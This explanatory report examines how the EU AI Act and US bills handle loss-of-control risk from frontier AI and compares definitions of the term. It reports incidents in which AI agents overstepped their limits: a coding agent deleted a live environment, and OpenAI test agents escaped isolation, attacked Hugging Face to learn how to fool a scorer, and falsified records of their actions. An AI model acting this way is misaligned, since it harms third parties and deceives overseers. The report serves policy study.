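# Regulating loss-of-control and frontier AI risks: what risk-tiered laws leave out, and what is proposed in addition

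## Risk-tiered AI laws and general-purpose models

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort AI systems by the harm they could do and put the heaviest duties on the most dangerous. The best-known example, the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in June 2024, classes a system mainly by what people use it for. This works reasonably well for a program that ranks job applicants, but much less well for the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which have no single use. Some researchers also fear that such models could one day act in ways that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop. This loss of control could begin inside the company that made the model, before the company sells it. Lawmakers in Brussels, in several American states and in the US Congress have since written or proposed rules for the models themselves and for the companies that train them.

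These texts share several technical terms. A *model* is a mathematical function, fitted by computer to large amounts of data, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers this fitting produces, and anyone who has them can run or copy the model. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations the fitting takes. A *system* is the product a company builds around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-4 was one of the models inside it. An *agent* is a system that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out with little human input between steps. A *general-purpose AI model* is the AI Act's term for a model that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at any given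 time.

### How risk-based regulation works

Risk-based regulation is regulation whose duties grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm that lawmakers expect. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two, and engineers commonly read "combination" as multiplication:

expected harm = probability × severity

A fault with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing ten people causes an expected 0.1 deaths a year. So does a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a hundred. A regulator who followed the formula strictly would spend the same effort on both.

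The formula does not determine how much risk to leave in place. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) lists four possible aims, taken from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese: remove all risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance the reduction against its cost. The EU chose the last because its treaties require legislation to go no further than its objectives demand. Ebers argues that such a law should also count a technology's benefits, rest on evidence, treat different technologies alike when their effects are alike, and allow wrong classifications to be corrected.

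A risk-tiered law does much of this weighing in advance. The legislature draws up categories, attaches duties to each, and leaves companies to find the category that applies to them. This is cheap to run, and it lets a regulator with few staff concentrate on a short list. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the four tiers of the EU law:

- **Prohibited.** Nobody may use these systems at all. Social scoring by governments is an example.
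- **High-risk.** Companies may sell these systems if they manage the risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. Software that sifts job applications belongs here.
- **Transparency duties.** A chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, unless this is obvious.
- **Minimal.** The Act imposes no duties on the rest, which is most AI. Spam filters are typical.

Teichmann compares these risk tiers with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a rule from industrial safety. Under ALARP, some risks are intolerable whatever the precautions. Others are tolerable once the operator has reduced them to the point where the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rest are small enough to leave alone.

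A system's risk tier depends mostly on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider (EU law's term for the developer) describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The idea comes from product safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates it with geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground. Even if the fabric is identical, a manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell it for roads and another to sell it for dams, because a failure in a dam does a different kind of damage.

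### The argument that the tiers miss loss of control

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped human control, conclude that tiered and use-specific regulation was never designed for that problem. It presupposes harms that a legislator can foresee. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system's tier follows from the use that its provider intends.
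2. Loss of control follows from what a model can do, how it behaves and the setting in which it runs.
3. Nobody can estimate the probability of loss of control from past frequencies.
4. So none of the tiers fits it.

The Act's text largely supports the view that a system's tier depends on its intended use, though "use" is a broad category. AI that serves as a safety component in a power grid is already high-risk, so the law would already regulate a system that got out of hand there. Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, as Teichmann stresses. But the duty to manage risks begins only once a system is classified as high-risk, as Ebers points out. Providers have some influence over that classification through their own documentation. A May 2022 draft of the Act would have exempted general-purpose providers from the high-risk duties if their instructions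 excluded high-risk uses, and Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would simply have excluded them. The more serious qualification is that the final Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the use, so the Act as a whole does not depend on intended use even though its four tiers do.

Danger can come from an AI model's capability, behaviour and setting. Boine and Rolnick cite researchers who took a model for discovering medicines, reversed the part that penalised toxicity, and obtained 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. This was misuse by people rather than loss of control, but the danger came from what the model could do, not from a sensitive sector or biased data. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case closer to loss of control, from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to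 fix. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution, and the service went down for 13 hours. The same model, given the same task on a test copy, would have harmed nobody. General coding assistants are not on the EU's high-risk list.

Giving the agent access to a live environment is, however, a decision about use, so a legislature could add "agents with permission to alter live infrastructure" to the high-risk list. This would help in one of the two scenarios that Bollinger and colleagues analyse, in which an institution deploys an agent legitimately, the agent pursues its objective beyond the limits its operators had in mind, and the operators check it less and less as they come to trust it. It would help little in the other scenario, in which an agent escapes its original environment and acquires computing resources for itself, because by then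 the agent has no deployer and no intended use. It would also not cover a model that its developer is still testing. The Act governs systems that companies place on the market, put into service or use in the EU, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that systems purely for scientific research and development fall outside it.

The claim about probability rests on a distinction between risk and uncertainty, which Ebers traces to the economist Frank Knight. Risk in this narrow sense has known odds, as in life insurance, while uncertainty means the odds are unknown. Bollinger and colleagues write that they could not validate their detection methods against real cases of loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one. Suppose, for illustration, that such an event would kill a billion people, and that informed guesses at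 its yearly probability run from one in a million to one in a hundred. The expected toll is then between a thousand and ten million deaths a year. A range that wide gives a regulator almost no help in choosing between a warning label and a prohibition. Experience may not narrow it in time either, because regulators can learn from an accident only if people can recover from it.

One good reply is that probabilities do not have to come from counting disasters. Nuclear engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves long before there had been many meltdowns. AI has near misses too, and the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, has documented hundreds of incidents of deceptive or non-compliant behaviour. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because reactor engineers had a physical theory of how a stuck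 valve leads to a meltdown. Nobody has a comparable theory of how deception in a chat leads to a catastrophe, so a count of incidents shows that such behaviour occurs, but not how close it is to causing a disaster.

The stronger reply is that the EU never had good data on how often the harms it did put into tiers occur. Ebers quotes the European Commission's admission that robust evidence of harm from AI "is scarce", and finds no document that explains how the Commission chose the items on the high-risk list. The EU classed exam-grading software as high-risk anyway, so missing statistics cannot by themselves explain why it left out loss of control. Loss of control differs from the listed harms in combining unknown odds with a severity that may have no upper limit and no remedy.

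None of the Act's tiers seems to fit the risk of losing control of a general-purpose model well. The minimal-risk tier imposes no duties, and the transparency tier's notice that the user is talking to a machine would not stop the machine. The high-risk duties would be more useful, but a company can meet many of them only if it knows the system's purpose, which determines the right test data and the right level of accuracy. Because nobody chooses to lose control of a model, a ban would have to apply to something earlier, such as a capability or a way of training. The Act's list of prohibitions instead covers practices that someone chooses, such as social scoring by a government.

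A risk-based law can weigh probability and severity without sorting systems by use. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a "risk-based system" in which duties vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A regulator could also judge each model case by case on evidence from tests. The argument against risk-tiered laws therefore succeeds where tiers depend on intended use, but it does not refute the broader idea that the law should be stricter where expected harm is greater. It shows only that estimates of expected harm will sometimes rest on judgement instead of data.

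### Two criticisms of the EU's compromise

Boine and Rolnick argued in 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, that its drafters had an outdated picture of AI. The Commission published its plan in February 2020 and its draft in April 2021. Public debate in those years centred on statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending and which journalists had found to be biased against Black defendants. Boine and Rolnick argue that the drafters took three mistaken beliefs from such cases: that AI is dangerous only in high-stakes contexts, that it harms only individuals, and that the harm comes from the data. GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, had come out in June 2020, ten months before the draft.

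Lawmakers struggled to fit general-purpose systems into later drafts of the Act. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed treating these systems as having no intended purpose, so that they would trigger no duties. The draft of May 2022 instead applied most of the high-risk duties to them, except where providers excluded risky uses. By November 2022 the Council had postponed the question to a later act. ChatGPT was released within days, and the European Parliament then wrote a separate set of duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models.

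Boine and Rolnick compared applying risk-tiered laws to general-purpose models to fitting a square peg into a round hole, because the high-risk rules presume that a system's purpose is known before it is built. A developer of a general-purpose model cannot choose data that represent the affected population, because it does not know who that population will be. The school or emergency service that later adopts the model knows, but lacks the money and the access to retrain it. Boine and Rolnick thought the Parliament's version was a clear improvement, but doubted that anyone could yet meet its demand for "appropriate levels" of predictability.

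Boine and Rolnick fault the EU for thinking too much about uses, but Ebers argues that it has abandoned them. He holds that a truly risk-based law regulates applications, not the technology itself. The final Act instead places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Ebers objects that the Act never specifies which risks these are, and that it defines them by their effect on the market or on society as a whole, whereas its general definition of risk refers to the probability of a harm. He also rejects training compute as the measure of danger. He argues that smaller models can be as risky as larger ones, and that the EU set its threshold largely for political reasons, after France and Germany had lobbied to keep two European start-ups below it. He writes that such regulation has "nothing in common"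 with risk-based regulation.

CCIA Europe, an industry association, supported the research, though Ebers describes the work as independent. Ebers's description of the model rules is largely accurate for 2024. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks providers must assess, which fills part of the gap. His conclusion is harder to accept. By his own account the high-risk list is also the product of political bargaining and "largely arbitrary", so a standard strict enough to disqualify the model rules would also disqualify most of the Act. He concedes, too, that many harms are hard to measure and that risk-based regulation usually needs to be combined with other rules. His remedies are moderate and would keep the model rules in place. He wants the Commission to replace or supplement the compute threshold with better benchmarks and to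 develop a common method for assessing systemic risk.

The main disagreement is about whether a model can cause harm before anyone builds an application with it. If it cannot, Ebers is right that rules for models crudely duplicate rules for uses. If a model can do serious damage while its developer is still testing it, a law that covers only applications applies too late, however good the evidence behind it.

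### What "beyond risk-based" can mean

Proposals to go beyond risk-based regulation vary widely. The most modest adds separate rules for models alongside the tiers for uses, as the EU did. American states have adopted such rules without having tiers first. Their laws require large developers, whatever their models are used for, to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and govern the use of their models inside the company.

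Others would regulate companies, based on their size or activity. A company's duties would then cover everything it does with its models, including experiments that never become products. In practice, legislators mix the two approaches. The Great American AI Act, a draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have covered only developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and had trained a sufficiently large model. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but it is easy to check, and a revenue threshold exempts small firms.

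Some would go further and put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, just as drug makers must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Boine and Rolnick lean in this direction when they write that companies should release their systems "once they are proved to be safe". They also explain that this would be hard because no one can test a general-purpose model on every possible input in every context. The effect of such a rule would depend largely on how much proof the regulator demanded.

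Legislators can also ban certain capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Senators did not expect that proposal, or two rival AI bills, to advance soon. Other proposals would bind states by treaty, on the ground that a strict national law only shifts development elsewhere. According to research cited by Bollinger and colleagues, the only historical precedent for governing a powerful dual-use technology internationally is non-proliferation combined with norms of use, and this approach may not suit AI well.

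Most of these proposals to go beyond risk-based regulation still depend on judgements about risk. A compute threshold is a guess about which models are likely to be dangerous. A licensing authority would assess evidence of how likely and how severe the harm is, much as a drug regulator does. A ban on superintelligence rests on a judgement that the expected harm exceeds any benefit, which is how Teichmann explains the EU's ban on social scoring. The proposals differ in what they regulate, how early they apply and who bears the consequences when the evidence is unclear. An outright ban goes furthest, because once it is law, no one assesses individual cases.

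### The laws and bills

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In the United States, states acted before the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows how closely the California and New York laws and the Illinois bill resemble one another. All three set duties for developers of frontier models and place the heaviest on those with large revenues. The Illinois bill would also require outside audits.

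Congress has passed no comparable law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the introduction of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with the same transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Federal legislation could also affect the state laws. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want national standards to replace a patchwork of state laws. The last text is a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude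 models, had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026.

| Law or bill | Date | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted 13 June 2024 | In force; model duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU; providers of general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
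| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers above all |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Awaiting the governor's signature at last report, in June 2026 | Frontier developers, with outside audits for large ones |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not enacted | Frontier developers across the US, with duties that rise with size |
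| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked 16 October 2026 | Draft; Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws | Would bind developers of the most advanced models |

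## What "loss of control" means

Several of these laws and bills name loss of control as a danger, but few define it. Other industries have no definition that can be readily applied to AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that the phrase can refer to a skidding car, an aircraft off its flight path or a missing radioactive source. Unlike an AI agent, none of these makes plans, so people writing about AI have had to develop their own definitions.

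### The definitions side by side

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control, but its definition has no legal force. The EU's definition is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the voluntary code of practice that deals with systemic risk. California's SB 53 (2025) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) don't define the term, but both use it, or something close to it, in their lists of *catastrophic risks*, which large developers must plan for, and *critical safety incidents*, which have already happened.

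| Text | Wording | Is harm part of the test? | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" | No | Yes |
| European Commission, code of practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Only through the general test for systemic risk | No |
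| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Yes: a risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes: at least one injury | No |
| FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk | "evading control of such developer or a user" | Yes: the same thresholds as in California | No |
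| FRONTIER Act, critical safety incident | "Loss of control of such model" | No | No |

The international report defines loss of control by whether control can be recovered. Its 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this wording leaves out cases where recovery is possible but ruinously hard. The report's 2026 edition includes these cases as well as those where recovery is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency scheme on the distinction between the two, which makes sense because responders can do something only where recovery is possible.

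The EU's test is reliability, which is much easier to meet. If a model ignores one instruction in a hundred, people cannot "reliably direct" it, so on a literal reading the definition covers products already on sale. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading. The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must be able to affect the EU market significantly and at scale, and an agent that wipes one company's database does not meet that standard. The code supports their argument, because it tells companies to resolve doubts about its list of risks by using the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Difficulty of reversal is only one of six further traits that companies should weigh.

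The American texts use both "evading control" and "loss of control", which differ in meaning. "Evading control" implies that the model does something to get away. "Loss of control" describes the people's position and can result from their own mistake. An engineer who deletes the only means of stopping a model has lost control of it, even though the model did nothing to get away. The two texts also treat harm differently. If a model escaped from its developer and stole $900 million without injuring anyone, California would not class this as a loss-of-control incident, but the FRONTIER Act probably would. The bill's wording is only six words long, with no qualification, and could also cover a coding agent that ignores an instruction, so a regulator or a court would have to decide which cases count.

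A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, goes furthest by defining loss of control. But its definition includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which describes a large share of ordinary software errors.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried to settle what "loss of control" means by looking at how writers describe such events. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail for a cost estimate. They rated each scenario on *severity*, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

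Stix and colleagues call the mildest degree *deviation*, in which a system does something unwanted but people can easily contain the damage. In one of their examples, OpenAI's agent Operator bought an item when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In a *bounded loss of control*, the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports until people manage to take it offline. A *strict loss of control* is total and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control.

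What separates the degrees in practice is money. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. They placed the upper end at $550 trillion, for illustration, and converted costs into a score from 0 to 100:

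score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62. The lowest-cost of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. Eight scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" does not cover small failures.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because people who write about future AI disasters tend to pick large ones. The shortage of small scenarios may reflect what writers find worth describing rather than what the term means. The exact cutoff also didn't affect how the sample was sorted, since any figure between $1.4 billion and $30 billion would have given the same result. Stix and colleagues had so little data on persistence that they used a single cost estimate for both persistence and severity, so their graph cannot show an event that is hard to stop but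 does little damage. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that none of the boundaries is exact.

The top category also has a gap. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that an irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone, since people could survive but no longer decide anything important. Apollo's wording allows for this outcome, but all four of its strict scenarios end in extinction.

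The vocabulary is still useful. "AI systems have already escaped control" and "loss of control could end humanity" can both be defensible, but only because they refer to different degrees of loss of control. Stix and colleagues worry that people who hear small failures described in catastrophic terms will stop listening.

### Misuse, malfunction, dependence and security breaches

Loss of control differs from misuse, which starts with a person who wants to cause harm. If a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, the model is under the criminal's control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes the two by origin: loss of control arises inside the system and misuse outside it, although a system out of control could also carry out a cyberattack. Governments divide their work in the same way. South Korea's AI Safety Institute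 has loss of control in its remit, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity. A single act can be both, however. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions people who deliberately release a highly autonomous system, and once they can no longer recall it, their misuse also becomes a loss of control.

Most malfunctions leave people in control of the system, but some can cause a loss of control. A hospital can switch off a program that miscalculates doses, and the international report covers such faults in a separate chapter on reliability. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers for a loss of control. One is *misalignment*, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users. The other is a fault without such a tendency, such as a bug that locks operators out of a power grid.

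People can also lose control by handing decisions to AI little by little, without any system disobeying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this *passive* loss of control. In the *active* kind, systems undermine oversight, and the report's chapter on loss of control covers only that kind. The *Singapore Consensus* includes passive loss of control, while Stix and colleagues leave it out as too uncertain for their method. Early evidence of how dependence might grow includes a clinical study, cited in the international report, in which doctors who had worked with AI support for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

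In a security breach, someone enters a computer system without permission. A thief who steals a model's weights takes control of the model from the developer, so someone still controls it. The EU code blurs this distinction by using one term, "(self-)exfiltration", both for theft by an outsider and for a model that copies itself out. In the best-documented case so far, the same event was a security breach for one company and arguably a loss of control for another.

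### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet and work separately, but they got around both restrictions.

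In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

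Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

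Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

The definitions give different results in this case. The agents arguably operated outside anyone's control for more than a week, but regaining control was not "extremely costly". Many of the runs had ended by 12 July, and OpenAI began stopping the rest on the day an alert flagged them. The international report's definition therefore does not fit. The literal wording of the EU code fits, since OpenAI had plainly failed to direct its models reliably, though an effect on the whole EU market is hard to see. California's incident definition does not fit, because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER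 Act's undefined phrase fits on an ordinary reading. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident also depends on other provisions.

On Apollo's scale the incident looks like a deviation, since the damage in these accounts is far below $1.4 billion. But the scale measures how hard it is to interrupt harm, and here the difficulty was noticing it. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, without saying that this was one.

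### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a company believes it is testing an AI agent in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. The agent sends a false tip about a murder to a real police website, where the tip ends up in spam, and then carries on with its task.

Whether the false tip counts as loss of control depends on how broad the definition is. The agent took one unwanted action, and people can still stop or correct it. The international report's definition and Apollo's both exclude it. Only a very literal reading of the EU code, or a definition like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would put it in the same category as a model that nobody can shut down.

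A more serious case would be a model that copies its weights to servers its developer cannot find and keeps running there without harming anyone. The international report's definition applies because the model is outside anyone's control and, if it has spread widely, regaining control may be impossible. The EU code's definition also applies because nobody can shut the copy down. The case would meet two of the FRONTIER Act's incident definitions, since the bill also lists the removal of model weights without requiring any harm. California requires death or injury for both types of incident, so the case would not count as a loss-of-control incident there.

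Apollo's scale gives the oddest result. Its formula classes a harmless escape as a deviation because it does almost no damage, even though Apollo describes deviations as easy to contain. The scale cannot represent an event that is high in persistence but low in severity. The law still has good reason to count such an escape. A virus that has leaked from a laboratory is an emergency before anyone falls ill, because the laboratory can no longer control what happens next.

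Suppose that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on AI so heavily that they would collapse without it, although every system still obeys its operator. Switching the systems off would be extremely costly, but they are not outside anyone's control, so this case meets only half of the international report's definition. The EU code refers to the ability to shut down "a model", which each operator still has in theory. The American texts require a single incident, and this case does not involve one.

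Dependence on AI systems alone seems too little to count as loss of control. Modern cities would collapse without electricity, yet nobody thinks electricity is out of human control. That changes if the systems also come to set the aims, so that officials approve recommendations they can no longer judge. Short of that, dependence is better described as what Stix and colleagues call a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have enough ability, access and authority that one fault could set off a bounded or strict loss of control.

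### Poor containment or misaligned behaviour

On one reading, OpenAI was to blame for the July incident. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had also set the agents tasks that may have been impossible and given some agents very large amounts of computing power to keep trying. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

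On the other reading, the models' own behaviour was at fault. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway. A few refused, and one called what it saw "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." The situation therefore did not force every agent to respond the same way. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

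The international report defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, so an agent can be misaligned without malice, even if it is only trying too hard to pass a test. The company still bears some responsibility for misaligned behaviour because it trained the models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

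One of OpenAI's measurements supports both readings. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Ordinary safeguards would probably have prevented most of the damage, but they would have done so by holding back a tendency the models had. If the number of attackers had fallen a hundredfold, seven of the 700 would have remained, although the safeguards' real effect could be larger because agents drew one another in.

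The two readings lead to different remedies. If containment was the problem, better isolation and monitoring would solve it. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable. Safety engineers would resist choosing between the two readings. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis from other industries, warns against fixing only the event that set off a failure and says investigators should ask how the organisation let its controls become inadequate. That fits OpenAI's case well, because the company repaired its systems in early July and resumed testing before the leaders of that response understood that its agents were communicating. But models would still need to be trained to stop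 when a task cannot be done.

The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, studied mainly the period from 7 to 13 July and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could redact their text, though they say they flag every redaction that matters to their conclusions. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini notes, so outsiders cannot tell how far the wording encouraged their behaviour.

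### How likely the extreme cases are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for an extreme loss of control. A system must have the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the chance. In February 2026 the report judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough, and that they reliably failed at longer tasks. The July incident has made that judgement partly out of date. Individual runs ended, but hundreds of agents kept a shared project going for days, divided the work and broke into a real company's systems. The report also notes that some experts dismiss the extreme scenarios because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, but in July nobody had switched on the monitoring that existed.

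The incident is much weaker evidence that a model would resist being stopped. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the attack faded as their runs ended. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the reasoning about false records concerned the automatic scorer, not human investigators. The *Singapore Consensus* is similarly cautious about laboratory studies in which models copy themselves or resist shutdown. It treats them as evidence about separate abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

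How far such an incident should raise anyone's estimate of catastrophe depends on a comparison. Small failures are to be expected in a world that is heading for a disaster, but also in a world where companies learn from small failures and avoid one. In the language of probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if disaster is coming ÷ chance of the incident if it is not)

Someone who began at 1% would move to about 2% if they thought the incident twice as likely in the first world as in the second, and to about 9% if they thought it ten times as likely. Nobody has a good way to measure that ratio, so two careful people can study the same incident and reach very different estimates.

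Counting incidents would not supply the missing number either. OpenAI ran its tests with weak safeguards and on tasks that invited cheating, so the failure rate in such tests may be far higher than in ordinary products. A count would also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed, and OpenAI learned what its own agents had done only after their victim had gone public.

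## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act deals with loss of control mainly through its separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act itself defines systemic risk, sets out how to classify models and lists a few duties. Most of the detail is in the voluntary code of practice.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The Act uses a market test even for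 dangers such as loss of control because it rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its single market.

The condition about capabilities is relative, so a model can drop out of the definition when newer models overtake it, even though it is no less capable than before. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code favour this narrow scope. In a statement that accompanied the European Commission's text, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and urged the Commission to confirm that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier. That would let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies, but it could leave out older models that are still able to evade their operators.

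Recital 110 lists dangers that international discussions had already identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help judges interpret it, but they impose no duties. Recital 110 also links systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools, and states that the risk can arise at any point in the model's life.

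### How a model comes under the rules

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if benchmarks or other technical methods show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission.

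The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of people and businesses that use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. None of the criteria concerns the developer's intended purpose for the model, which lets the Act cover systems that its risk tiers miss.

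Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders and thieves.

The article does not name specific risks or set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Until the EU has formal technical standards, companies may rely on the code to show that they comply.

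### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

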